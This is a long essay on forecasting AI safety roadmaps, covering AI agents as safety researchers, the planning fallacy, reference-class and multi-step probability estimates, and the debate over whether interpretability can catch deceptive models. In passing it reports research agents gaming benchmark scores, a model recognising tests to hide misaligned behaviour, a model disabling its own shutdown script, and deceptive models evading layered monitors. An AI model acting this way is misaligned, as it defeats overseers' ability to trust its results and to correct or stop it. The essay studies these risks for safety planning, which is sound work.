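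More hopefully, Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. If so, losing the written record matters less. However, part of the evidence that a model is safe comes from reading what it writes, so any improvement in safety becomes harder to confirm as the record gets worse.

### AI systems as safety researchers

The people who planned chips and fusion reactors could assume that humans would do the research at about the usual speed. That assumption no longer holds for AI safety.

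Chen and colleagues used AI agents to research the ten model failures, which included deception, giving in to jailbreaks and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and then used it to train a small model. A separate system scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could build on one another's results.

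The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, while the humans received $150.

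The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the best of 150 noisy scores will look better than it is. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively could tamper with the scoring itself.

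In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten chosen failures, not alignment as a whole, but the result suggests that the approach can also work on larger models.

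All of this depended on having benchmarks. Where none exist, somebody has to judge which ideas are promising, and AI systems have so far done this badly. Baig and colleagues built *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had strong and clearly different opinions. A human's choice matches the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so even that score is hard to distinguish from guessing.

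Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. So judgment about safety research does not seem to improve automatically with general ability.

The test has weaknesses. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 apparently had no web search and did little reasoning, so both may have judged the proposals superficially. Fable 5 also scored 69% on pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. *TastyBench*, an earlier-stage attempt to test research judgment, found that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, although the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

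The two sets of results are compatible. Chen and colleagues' agents did not need good judgment, because they could try 150 ideas and keep whichever scored best on the benchmarks. Giving them a human idea to start from made no difference either. An agent that can't tell good proposals from bad ones loses most of this advantage when a bad choice wastes months of work and no benchmark reveals the mistake.

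### What mathematics suggests about old timetables

How long problems took to solve in the past can quickly become irrelevant, as it has in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

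A forecaster relying on the earlier record would have expected at most about one solution a year, or half a solution in six months. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of at least 60, even though it used a large reference class and 34 years of data. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the new results were not just easy counterexamples.

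Mathematics was unusually well suited to this because a computer program can check a proof, and an AI system can try thousands of approaches without building or training anything. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined a batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Each result took about three hours of computing on average on OpenAI's ordinary professional service, and 42% came with a complete proof that a computer had checked. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, whereas mistakes in a safety technique can go unnoticed for much longer.

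Even in mathematics, the speed-up was uneven. The October batch contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. Counting results can also exaggerate progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that mathematical discovery has probably sped up but that its value is hard to measure. It also covers software security, where reports of serious flaws have grown more slowly than reports of minor ones, and the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks has grown more slowly still.

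The parts of safety research most like mathematics could speed up in the same way. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this has begun for failures with good benchmarks, so a forecast based on how long humans used to take to fix such failures probably gives too late a date. The same may be true of some engineering steps in interpretability, such as labelling features, which AI systems already do in bulk.

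We have much less reason to expect a similar jump in detecting deception. Researchers could use AI systems to generate many more candidate techniques, but they would still need a way to tell which ones work on a model that is hiding something. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous here because flawed human judgment lets their errors through. Faster research would then produce more techniques that seem to work, without making it easier to tell which ones do. Some of the necessary experiments also take days to run, even if an AI system can think of them quickly.

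AI also speeds up the development of new models. A safety technique has to work on whatever model developers have built by the time the technique is ready, whereas a mathematical problem doesn't get harder while people work on it and, as djbinder writes, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". Even a large speed-up in safety research therefore might not make a technique mature any sooner if the models improve just as fast.

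## How can a roadmap date be turned into a probability?

Most roadmaps give a date without saying how likely it is. A reader who needs a probability can look at how long similar projects took, or can estimate the odds for each step and combine them. Both methods start from the problem that people usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. They observed that scientists and writers are notoriously prone to it, even after missing many of their own deadlines. Wishful thinking is only part of the explanation, because people often underestimate how long a project will take even when they are penalized for it.

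Kahneman and Tversky blamed the way people plan, which is to think through the parts of a project and give little thought to how similar projects went. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather is normal. Each disturbance is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent events each have a 5% chance of delaying a project, the chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of delay.

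For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses to predict when they would submit them. The students gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as it could, and a date assuming everything went as badly as it could.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Share who finished in time |
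|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. The averages exclude four students who still had not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew that such students typically need about 1.6 times as long as they expect could have corrected the dates quite well. A roadmap may likewise put its milestones in a sensible order but date nearly all of them too early.

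Remembering past delays doesn't fix the problem by itself. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks. Of the students who were only asked to predict when they would finish, 29% finished by the time they predicted. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, and 38% of them finished by their predicted time, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits, and describe how the assignment could end up taking that long. Their average prediction was almost exactly right, and 60% finished by the time they predicted.

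But the third group's individual predictions were no more accurate. The typical error was about two days in all three groups, though the third group's predictions were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. This kind of correction can make roadmap dates right on average but still leave each date unreliable.

The students blamed their earlier delays on causes that seemed temporary and specific to the occasion, so they saw no reason to expect another. Fusion planners could say the same of a budget cut, a pandemic or a faulty part. Outsiders tend to make the opposite error. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when somebody else would finish, the predicted dates were too late.

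### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how Kahneman and his teammates estimated the time they would need to write a school curriculum in Israel. Their written estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

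The expert's answer gives a probability for every date. By his figures, which he already knew when he wrote down his own estimate, the team had almost no chance of finishing within 30 months, a 60% chance of finishing within ten years and a 40% chance of never finishing.

Reference class forecasting turns the question that the expert had to answer into a standard procedure. As Flyvbjerg describes it, the forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The forecaster then finds out how those projects turned out, including how widely the results varied. Finally, the forecaster places the new project within that distribution, moving it away from the average only if there is evidence that it differs.

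Flyvbjerg and a consulting firm did this for the British government, using the costs of completed transport projects, including 172 road projects. The table shows how much a planner should add to the estimated cost, depending on how much risk of going over budget the planner will accept.

| Accepted risk of going over budget | Add for a road | Add for a railway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
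| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

A road with an estimated cost of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for an 80% chance. The first practical use was a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. The railway figures gave £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance. Kahneman and Tversky had warned that such safety margins are usually too small, because people stay close to the number they started with.

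The method also works for dates if the forecaster records how long each project took relative to its plan. Kahneman and Tversky recommended percentages because they make different technologies easier to compare. Suppose a roadmap published in 2026 lists a new technique for delivery by 2030, and a reader uses the four inventions from the 2001 chip roadmap as the reference class. High-κ insulators took 1.5 times as long as planned, the new transistor shape about 1.7 times as long and EUV twice as long, while the 450 mm wafer never reached volume production. Applied to a four-year plan, the three ratios give delivery dates of 2032, late 2032 and 2034, and the wafer adds a fourth outcome in which the technique is never delivered.

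None of the four would have arrived by 2030, and three would have arrived by 2034. Four cases are too few to show that the chance of success by 2030 is zero, so a common convention, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. That gives one in six, or 17%, by 2030, and four in six, or 67%, by 2034. These estimates are crude, but they are more useful to a planner than the date 2030 alone.

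Such a calculation ignores everything the team knows about its own project. Kahneman and Tversky suggested moving the team's estimate towards the average for similar steps, and moving it further when such teams are worse at predicting. Suppose a team expects a step to take four years, similar steps took seven on average, and the team correctly picks the longer of two steps 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the 80% into a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = 5.2 years.

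They admitted that nobody had systematically tested this procedure. The procedure also gives a best guess rather than a probability, and it doesn't account for the chance that a step never succeeds, so a forecaster has to estimate that risk separately.

Some planners give early dates deliberately. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation and cites cities that understate the cost of railways to win national funds. Such planners don't want a more accurate method, so he proposes independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts. The motive matters less to a roadmap's reader, who can compare the published date with past projects without the planners' help.

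### When branches meet

Many steps in a roadmap cannot start until several others have finished. In the invented crop-disease plan, the farm trial needed both a sensor and a pocket-sized reader. If each has a 50% chance of being ready on time and the two are independent, the chance that both are ready on time is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the trial has a 75% chance of starting late. An early reader cannot make up for a late sensor, because the trial must wait for the later of the two.

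GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of a guide for managers of US government projects, gives similar figures. If each branch has a 60% chance of being on time, two branches are both on time 36% of the time, and three are all on time 22% of the time. It also describes a Coast Guard ship's schedule, in which 57 paths led to a single delivery milestone, while a recent management review of the programme had identified only one risk. If the paths were independent, each would have needed a 98.8% chance of being on time for an even chance of meeting that milestone.

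Spare time reduces the problem, as it did for the reader, which was due a year before the sensor. Shared causes of delay can also reduce it. If the sensor and the reader are always late together because the same few engineers build both, the chance that the trial starts on time is a half instead of a quarter. Planners can also remove unnecessary requirements, and GAO's *Path Convergence* recommends checking for these wherever a large number of paths meet.

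### Five steps, worked through

Steps in sequence cause a different problem, because their delays add up. Suppose a roadmap has five steps, each planned to take one year. Each step has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of never working. These numbers are invented but not especially pessimistic, since each step is more likely to take one year than two and has an 80% chance of eventually working.

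If the steps are independent, the finishing year depends on how many of them take two years. The 5 and 10 in the table are the numbers of ways to choose which steps are slow. For example, there are ten ways to pick two slow steps out of five.

| Slow steps | Finished in year | Calculation | Probability | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5⁵ | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 × 0.5⁴ × 0.3 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
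| 2 | 7 | 10 × 0.5³ × 0.3² | 0.113 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 × 0.5² × 0.3³ | 0.068 | 0.305 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 × 0.5 × 0.3⁴ | 0.020 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3⁵ | 0.002 | 0.328 |

The plan has a 3% chance of finishing on time, in year 5, and a 24% chance of finishing by year 7. The chance of ever finishing is 33% (0.8⁵), so most of the risk comes from steps that never work, and extending the deadline would not remove that risk.

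The first three steps take at most six years, so by year 7 researchers have either completed all three or got stuck for good. The chance that they have completed them is 0.8³, or 51%, more than twice the chance for the whole plan. This matters if the first three steps are useful without the rest.

Now suppose that one common cause decides whether the steps can work at all. For example, all five might depend on the same assumption about how AI models store information. With probability 0.8 the assumption is right and every step eventually works, and with probability 0.2 it is wrong and none does. If it is right, each step takes one year with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and two years with probability 0.375. The chance of finishing by year 7 is then

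0.8 × (0.625⁵ + 5 × 0.625⁴ × 0.375 + 10 × 0.625³ × 0.375²)

which is 0.8 × (0.095 + 0.286 + 0.343) = 0.58.

The common cause might also determine how fast the work goes, so that all the steps are quick, all are slow or all fail. In that case the plan finishes in year 5 with probability 0.5 and in year 10 with probability 0.3.

| How the steps are related | By year 5 | By year 7 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
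| Independent | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| One cause decides whether they work | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| One cause decides whether they work and how fast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The odds for each step are the same in all three rows, so someone who asked experts only about each step separately could not tell whether the chance of finishing by year 7 was 24% or 58%. The experts also need to say what the steps have in common. If the first two rows seem equally plausible, the estimate should be about 41%, the average of the two.

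Real roadmaps have branches as well as sequences, which makes the calculation too long to do by hand. Project managers instead simulate the schedule thousands of times on a computer, drawing a new duration for each step in every run, and count how often it finishes by a given date. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* explains that this works only if the schedule has the right dependencies between steps. When the later steps are still vague, analysts can combine them into a few long steps before running the simulation.

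### Which past projects are similar enough?

Critics of reference classes object that the choice of class determines the answer. Using the four chip inventions gave the imaginary 2030 date a 17% chance of being met, but using forecasts of chip feature size would have made it look fairly likely to be met. The laser at NIF took three times as long as planned to reach ignition, and applying that ratio would move the date to 2038.

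Kahneman and Tversky accepted that several reference classes usually fit a project and that choosing one involves a trade-off. A broad class gives more data, but its members may have little in common with the new project. They also thought that some questions were essentially unique, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg also concedes that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. A method for detecting deception in an AI model would be new to everyone, whereas most transport projects are new only to the people building them.

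Even a large reference class can mislead. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-remembered conjectures had a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half were still open 117 years after they were posed. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 3% chance of being settled in any five-year period. AI Impacts acknowledges that the sample was biased, partly because very hard problems may be more memorable. A larger problem is that mathematicians settled the solved conjectures in the sample without AI. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after it had been open since 1859.

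A forecaster can best answer the objection by using several reference classes and showing all the results. The choice of class hardly matters if the results agree, but if they differ, the forecaster can average them, giving more weight to the classes that seem most similar, and should treat the disagreement as real uncertainty. Naming the classes before calculating anything makes it harder to pick a convenient one. The weights are still a matter of judgment, but the exercise can rule out extreme answers. For example, a 90% chance of meeting the date would be difficult to justify, because it is hard to find any class of techniques in which nine out of ten arrived on time when none had been invented at the time of the forecast.

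### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of each step has critics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

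Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks this kind of calculation goes wrong in three ways. Forecasters should judge each stage assuming all the earlier ones succeeded, but they rarely adjust their views enough when they only imagine those successes. They also forget that there may be other routes to the goal. And they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Ten stages at 80% each give 11% overall, while ten at 90% give 35%, and few people can reliably tell an 80% chance from a 90% one.

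Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the method to AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities, from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4%. They conceded that any framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds", but denied making the usual mistakes. They argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes, and that they had adjusted each probability for the success of the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today, but would also face a higher risk of war. This is careful, but it doesn't remove the third problem. Their ten probabilities average about 64%, the sort of middling number that people give when they are unsure.

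Yudkowsky goes too far, at least for roadmaps, when he calls the whole approach a "doomed methodology". Silver's forecast is only one case, and it attracted attention because it failed. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) defends the approach as a guard against the planning fallacy, because it makes people think about everything that has to go right. He also notes that businesses routinely multiply the share of customers who get through each stage of a sale, and that this works fairly well. But businesses have measured those shares many times, while nobody has measured how often researchers learn to read a deceptive model.

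Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded and if every step is necessary. The first condition matters because, in the five-step example, a common cause more than doubled the chance of finishing by year 7. The second can matter even more. Suppose researchers pursue two independent approaches to each step at once, each with the original odds. They fail at a step only if both approaches fail, with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and they finish it in one year with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The chance of completing the plan by year 7 rises from 24% to 76%.

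Few plans have an independent alternative at every step. For example, two interpretability tools that read the same activations might miss the same deceptive model. A sensible forecaster would therefore calculate the probability with and without shared causes and alternatives, then compare the results with a reference class. If the steps imply a 5% chance of success but similar projects succeeded half the time, the list of steps probably omits an alternative or treats related risks as independent. If the steps imply a 90% chance, the planning fallacy is a more likely explanation for the gap.

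### What a roadmap would have to state

To do these calculations, a reader first needs to know the conditions each date depends on, such as staff, computing power and access to the newest models. Kahneman and Tversky found that experts often assume normal conditions without stating this, and therefore express too much confidence. The 1976 fusion plan stated its conditions, but not how likely they were.

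A roadmap also needs a range of dates and a probability that the milestone will never be reached. Experts tend to make these ranges too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, the true value fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Telling people to widen their ranges helped little. Weather forecasters were an exception because they make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. People who write roadmaps don't get this practice, so they would do better to start with the range found in a reference class.

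Each milestone also needs a test that an outsider could apply. An entry for an auditing tool might read as follows, with invented numbers:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Auditors who did not build the tool find 95% of planted behaviours in new models, with false alarms on at most 5% of clean ones |
| Condition | At least 20 researchers have full access to the newest models |
| Probability that the condition holds | 70% |
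| If it holds | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2031, 75% by 2036, 15% never |
| Revision, March 2027 | Middle date moved from 2030 to 2031 because the tool failed on a new model design |

The 50% chance for 2031 applies only if the researchers get their access. With a 70% chance of access, the chance of getting both the access and the tool by 2031 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The overall chance of having the tool by then is higher only if it could also arrive without the access.

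Roadmaps most often leave out the last line of the entry, a log of every change with the old date and the reason. Anthropic's public archive of old goals comes close, though it describes confidence in words rather than numbers. With a full log, a reader can work out how far a team's dates usually move. After a few years, the team's own record could become a better reference class than chips or fusion.

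## When should a safety plan depend on reaching the last step?

The five-step plan had a 51% chance of completing its first three steps by year 7, but only a 24% chance of completing all five. A planner who needs only the first three steps is therefore much better off than one who needs all five. Safety researchers disagree about which position they are in. Some think interpretability can protect people from a deceptive model only if it gets close to the top of Hubinger's tree. Others doubt that it will ever get there and want to make better use of the tools they already have.

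### The case for aiming at the top

Hubinger argues that people usually get complicated things right through trial and error, but developers can't do this with a model's internal structure unless they can see how training changes it. Without strong transparency tools, they would have to get the structure right on the first try. He doubts people can do that with almost anything, because there are always problems nobody predicted. Of everything he thinks safety requires, he considers these tools the hardest to replace and the least likely to arrive by default.

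He also argues that stopping partway doesn't settle whether a model is deceptive. The tools at levels 4 and 5 would work only on models that are not deceptive, so a developer would have to know that its model was not deceptive before trusting them. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is deceptive, and a deceptive model is as likely to pass the check as a safe one, the chance is still 20% after the model passes.

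A tool that catches only some deceptive models still provides evidence. If a model has a 20% chance of being deceptive, and the tool catches half of deceptive models with no false alarms, a pass lowers that chance to 11%. To get it below 1%, the tool would have to catch about 96% of deceptive models, and someone would have to know that it did. Lower levels can therefore inform a decision without settling it, and how much they help depends on how sure the developer needs to be.

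By November 2025, Hubinger was not relying on interpretability alone. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he described most current language models as fairly well aligned and said the misaligned behaviour researchers had seen so far was easy to detect. He worried more about future training on long tasks, such as running a business, which could reward a model for gaining resources and influence. In early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training at 20–25%, and in 2025 he thought developers had hardly begun it.

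He still expected interpretability to matter, because a more capable model can act better in tests but is "not clearly" better at avoiding thoughts about what it is doing. This is more hopeful than his earlier view that a deceptive model might evade the tools by rarely thinking about deception. But interpretability is now one of nine lines of work on his list, as is control, which aims to make it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage the research it is helping with. He calls control a second layer of defence in case the other work is not finished in time.

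Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes a different case for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that people who know why a safety method works can tell when it is about to stop working. This is a serious advantage, because if they know only that it has worked so far, a new kind of model could break it without warning.

Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Attention heads are components that move information between words, and each of these had 64 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the team trains its models from scratch to be easy to interpret, and parts picked at random are much harder to interpret than the ones it isolates. Every existing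 technique scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's field has devised. He admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify a major effort.

One reader of Gao's essay replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Another defended the bet but said "promising" should mean that an approach might produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That standard is reasonable for choosing research, but few developers could wait ten years for a safety plan.

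### Why the top may be out of reach

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability has flaws as serious as those of behavioural tests. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. That view is appealing because a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, while faking its internal workings should be harder. Nanda's objection is that people who reason this way see the flaws in behavioural tests clearly but overlook those in interpretability.

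Networks spread concepts across many neurons, and current tools only partly untangle them, so they miss some. Nanda suspects that models contain some tidy mechanisms but also a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. Researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Proving that something is absent is also very hard, and he asks whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model, 99% or 99.99%. As a rough standard for high reliability, he suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural tests to meet that standard for superintelligent AI without a breakthrough.

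One reader of Nanda's essay argued that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for only about 20–50% of even the tiny parts they covered. Nanda thought combining many pieces that each made sense could still produce unexpected behaviour, but his main concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9%.

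A third reader thought complete coverage was unnecessary. On this view, a model that is nearly aligned will help make its successors more aligned, while a deceptive one will try to pass on its own goals. Researchers would then need to know only whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. This would make the middle of the tree much more valuable, but deceptive models might influence the measurement. A falling rate could mean that models had become less deceptive or better at evading the tool.

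Nanda was not very confident in his forecast, and he said he could not predict what would happen if thousands of AI systems did interpretability research. That possibility matters more now that AI agents have found better ways than researchers to reduce failures that a benchmark can measure. Adding AI researchers would help less with his point about absence, because it would not supply known correct answers to check results against.

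### Tools judged by nearer uses

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of this research is "probably dead". Nanda's team has accordingly stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and judges its methods by whether they help with a measurable task, such as winning an auditing game.

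The main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern linked to being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers did this without understanding most of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate tool, did no better.

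This is useful partial progress, because the original result would have made the model look safer than it was. It doesn't show that 8% is the true rate, because, as Nanda and colleagues note, it is hard to tell whether such an intervention reveals what the model would really do or causes the behaviour as a side effect.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, also persuaded them to change course. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these tools could reconstruct activations, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from trying the tools on practical tasks. They had expected a detector built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The team gave the tools a lower priority but did not call them useless, because they were good at finding things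 nobody had thought to look for.

Sometimes a method other than interpretability worked best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after users had asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. Once they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older and harsher critique, similarly argues that people can probably achieve most of the field's goals better without interpretability. The Sonnet 4.5 result is evidence in interpretability's favour, because work on the model's internals helped repair an alignment test that had failed.

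Critics of the change think it gives up too much. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that much of the safety field was no longer trying to solve the whole problem. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can still reduce risk substantially. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* says that a guarantee that an AI was honestly reporting its beliefs would transform the situation, and asks how the new approach could ever do the same. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that judging work by measured tasks crowds out understanding, because only work that beats simpler methods survives.

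*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a middle course in which an AI assistant is trained to do the interpreting. In one version, the assistant must reduce a model's activations to a short list of concepts that a person can inspect, then use that list to predict the model's behaviour. More computing power and data should make such assistants better. This approach would not require anyone to understand the whole model, but people would have to decide how far to trust the assistant.

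Nanda and colleagues do not want everyone to adopt their pragmatic approach. They call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and say they cannot rule out that it will work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach, so the whole field is small enough that a few teams could shift the balance between the two.

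Much of this dispute is about what the next researcher should work on, and both sides can be right about that. A field can pursue some long shots because it needs only a few of them to succeed. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can use only the techniques that exist that day, so the case for funding research on the last step doesn't justify relying on it.

### What the third step is worth

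The five-step example shows how much depends on the value of partial progress. Give the finished plan a value of 100. If only the end has value, the plan is worth 0.24 × 100, or about 24, by year 7. Now suppose the third step alone is worth 40 of the 100, perhaps because it produces a tool that catches ordinary faults but not a model that is hiding something. The same plan is then worth

0.51 × 40 + 0.24 × 60 = 35

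The steps are as hard as before. The plan is worth almost 50% more only because a team that gets stuck at the fourth or fifth step still has useful results.

The 40 is a judgment about which dangers matter most. Someone who thinks deceptive models cause nearly all the risk would put it close to zero, while someone more worried about careless or confused models might put it well above 40. It could even be negative if a partly working detector persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Another reader of Nanda's essay feared that people would become overconfident in their tools and make decisions on that basis.

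### Fallbacks and stopping rules

Suppose the planners also have a fallback that is certain to work but is worth only 30. It might combine close monitoring with strict limits on what the model may do. If they can pursue only one plan, they should choose the fallback if the tree is worth 24, but the tree if it is worth 35. The two plans are equally valuable when the third step is worth about 23.

They could also try the tree for a year and then decide. The first step has an even chance of working in that year. The chance of finishing by year 7 rises to 35% if it works and falls to 13% if it doesn't. The planners should continue in the first case and switch to the fallback in the second. Even if only finishing has value, this is worth 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 30, or about 32, which is better than committing to either plan at the start.

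| Choice | Only the end has value | Third step is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the tree | 24 | 35 |
| Take the fallback at once | 30 | 30 |
| Try the tree for a year, then switch if the first step has not worked | 32 | 38 |
| Pay for both, and use the fallback if the tree produces nothing better | 47 | 49 |

Funding both the tree and a fallback adds the most value but needs two budgets. It also makes partial progress matter less. The third step adds 11 points when the planners commit to the tree alone, but only about 3 when a fallback is ready, because falling short of the top would no longer leave them with nothing. A good fallback therefore makes it more reasonable to try for the top of the tree when success is unlikely.

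The fallback has to remain available, which is a problem for AI. The obvious candidate is reading a model's chain of thought, but models are getting harder to monitor this way. One reader told Nanda that this monitoring would quite likely not work on the systems people most need to control. A plan that treats today's monitoring as a permanent fallback has too high a value in the second row of the table.

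Combining methods makes a safety plan less dependent on reaching the last step. Suppose a monitor that reads reasoning catches 70% of harmful attempts, and a detector that reads activations catches 30%. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 79%. If the detector catches only attempts that the monitor would also catch, the total stays at 70%. This is why Nanda still values interpretability as one layer among several. Even a weak tool helps if it fails on different cases, and one that takes little compute can run constantly and trigger slower checks when it flags something. However, the calculation is too optimistic for a deceptive model, which could use information about both layers to wait for an opportunity that both would miss.

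A stopping rule needs a date and a test that people agree on before they start. Nanda's team aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is working. If a team has found no practical task to test its ideas on by then, it can extend the project, but Nanda and colleagues recommend doing so only once and with a new limit. They accept that such rules might cut off a breakthrough and that some research needs longer, but they think more researchers persist too long than give up too early.

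The same principle applies to a plan to detect deception, although two weeks would be unrealistic. Anthropic retired its alignment goal after the deadline had passed, and it had not said beforehand what would lead it to stop or what would replace the goal. If it had written a rule in advance, outsiders could more easily have told a sensible change of plan from a failure.

### A deadline that policy can move

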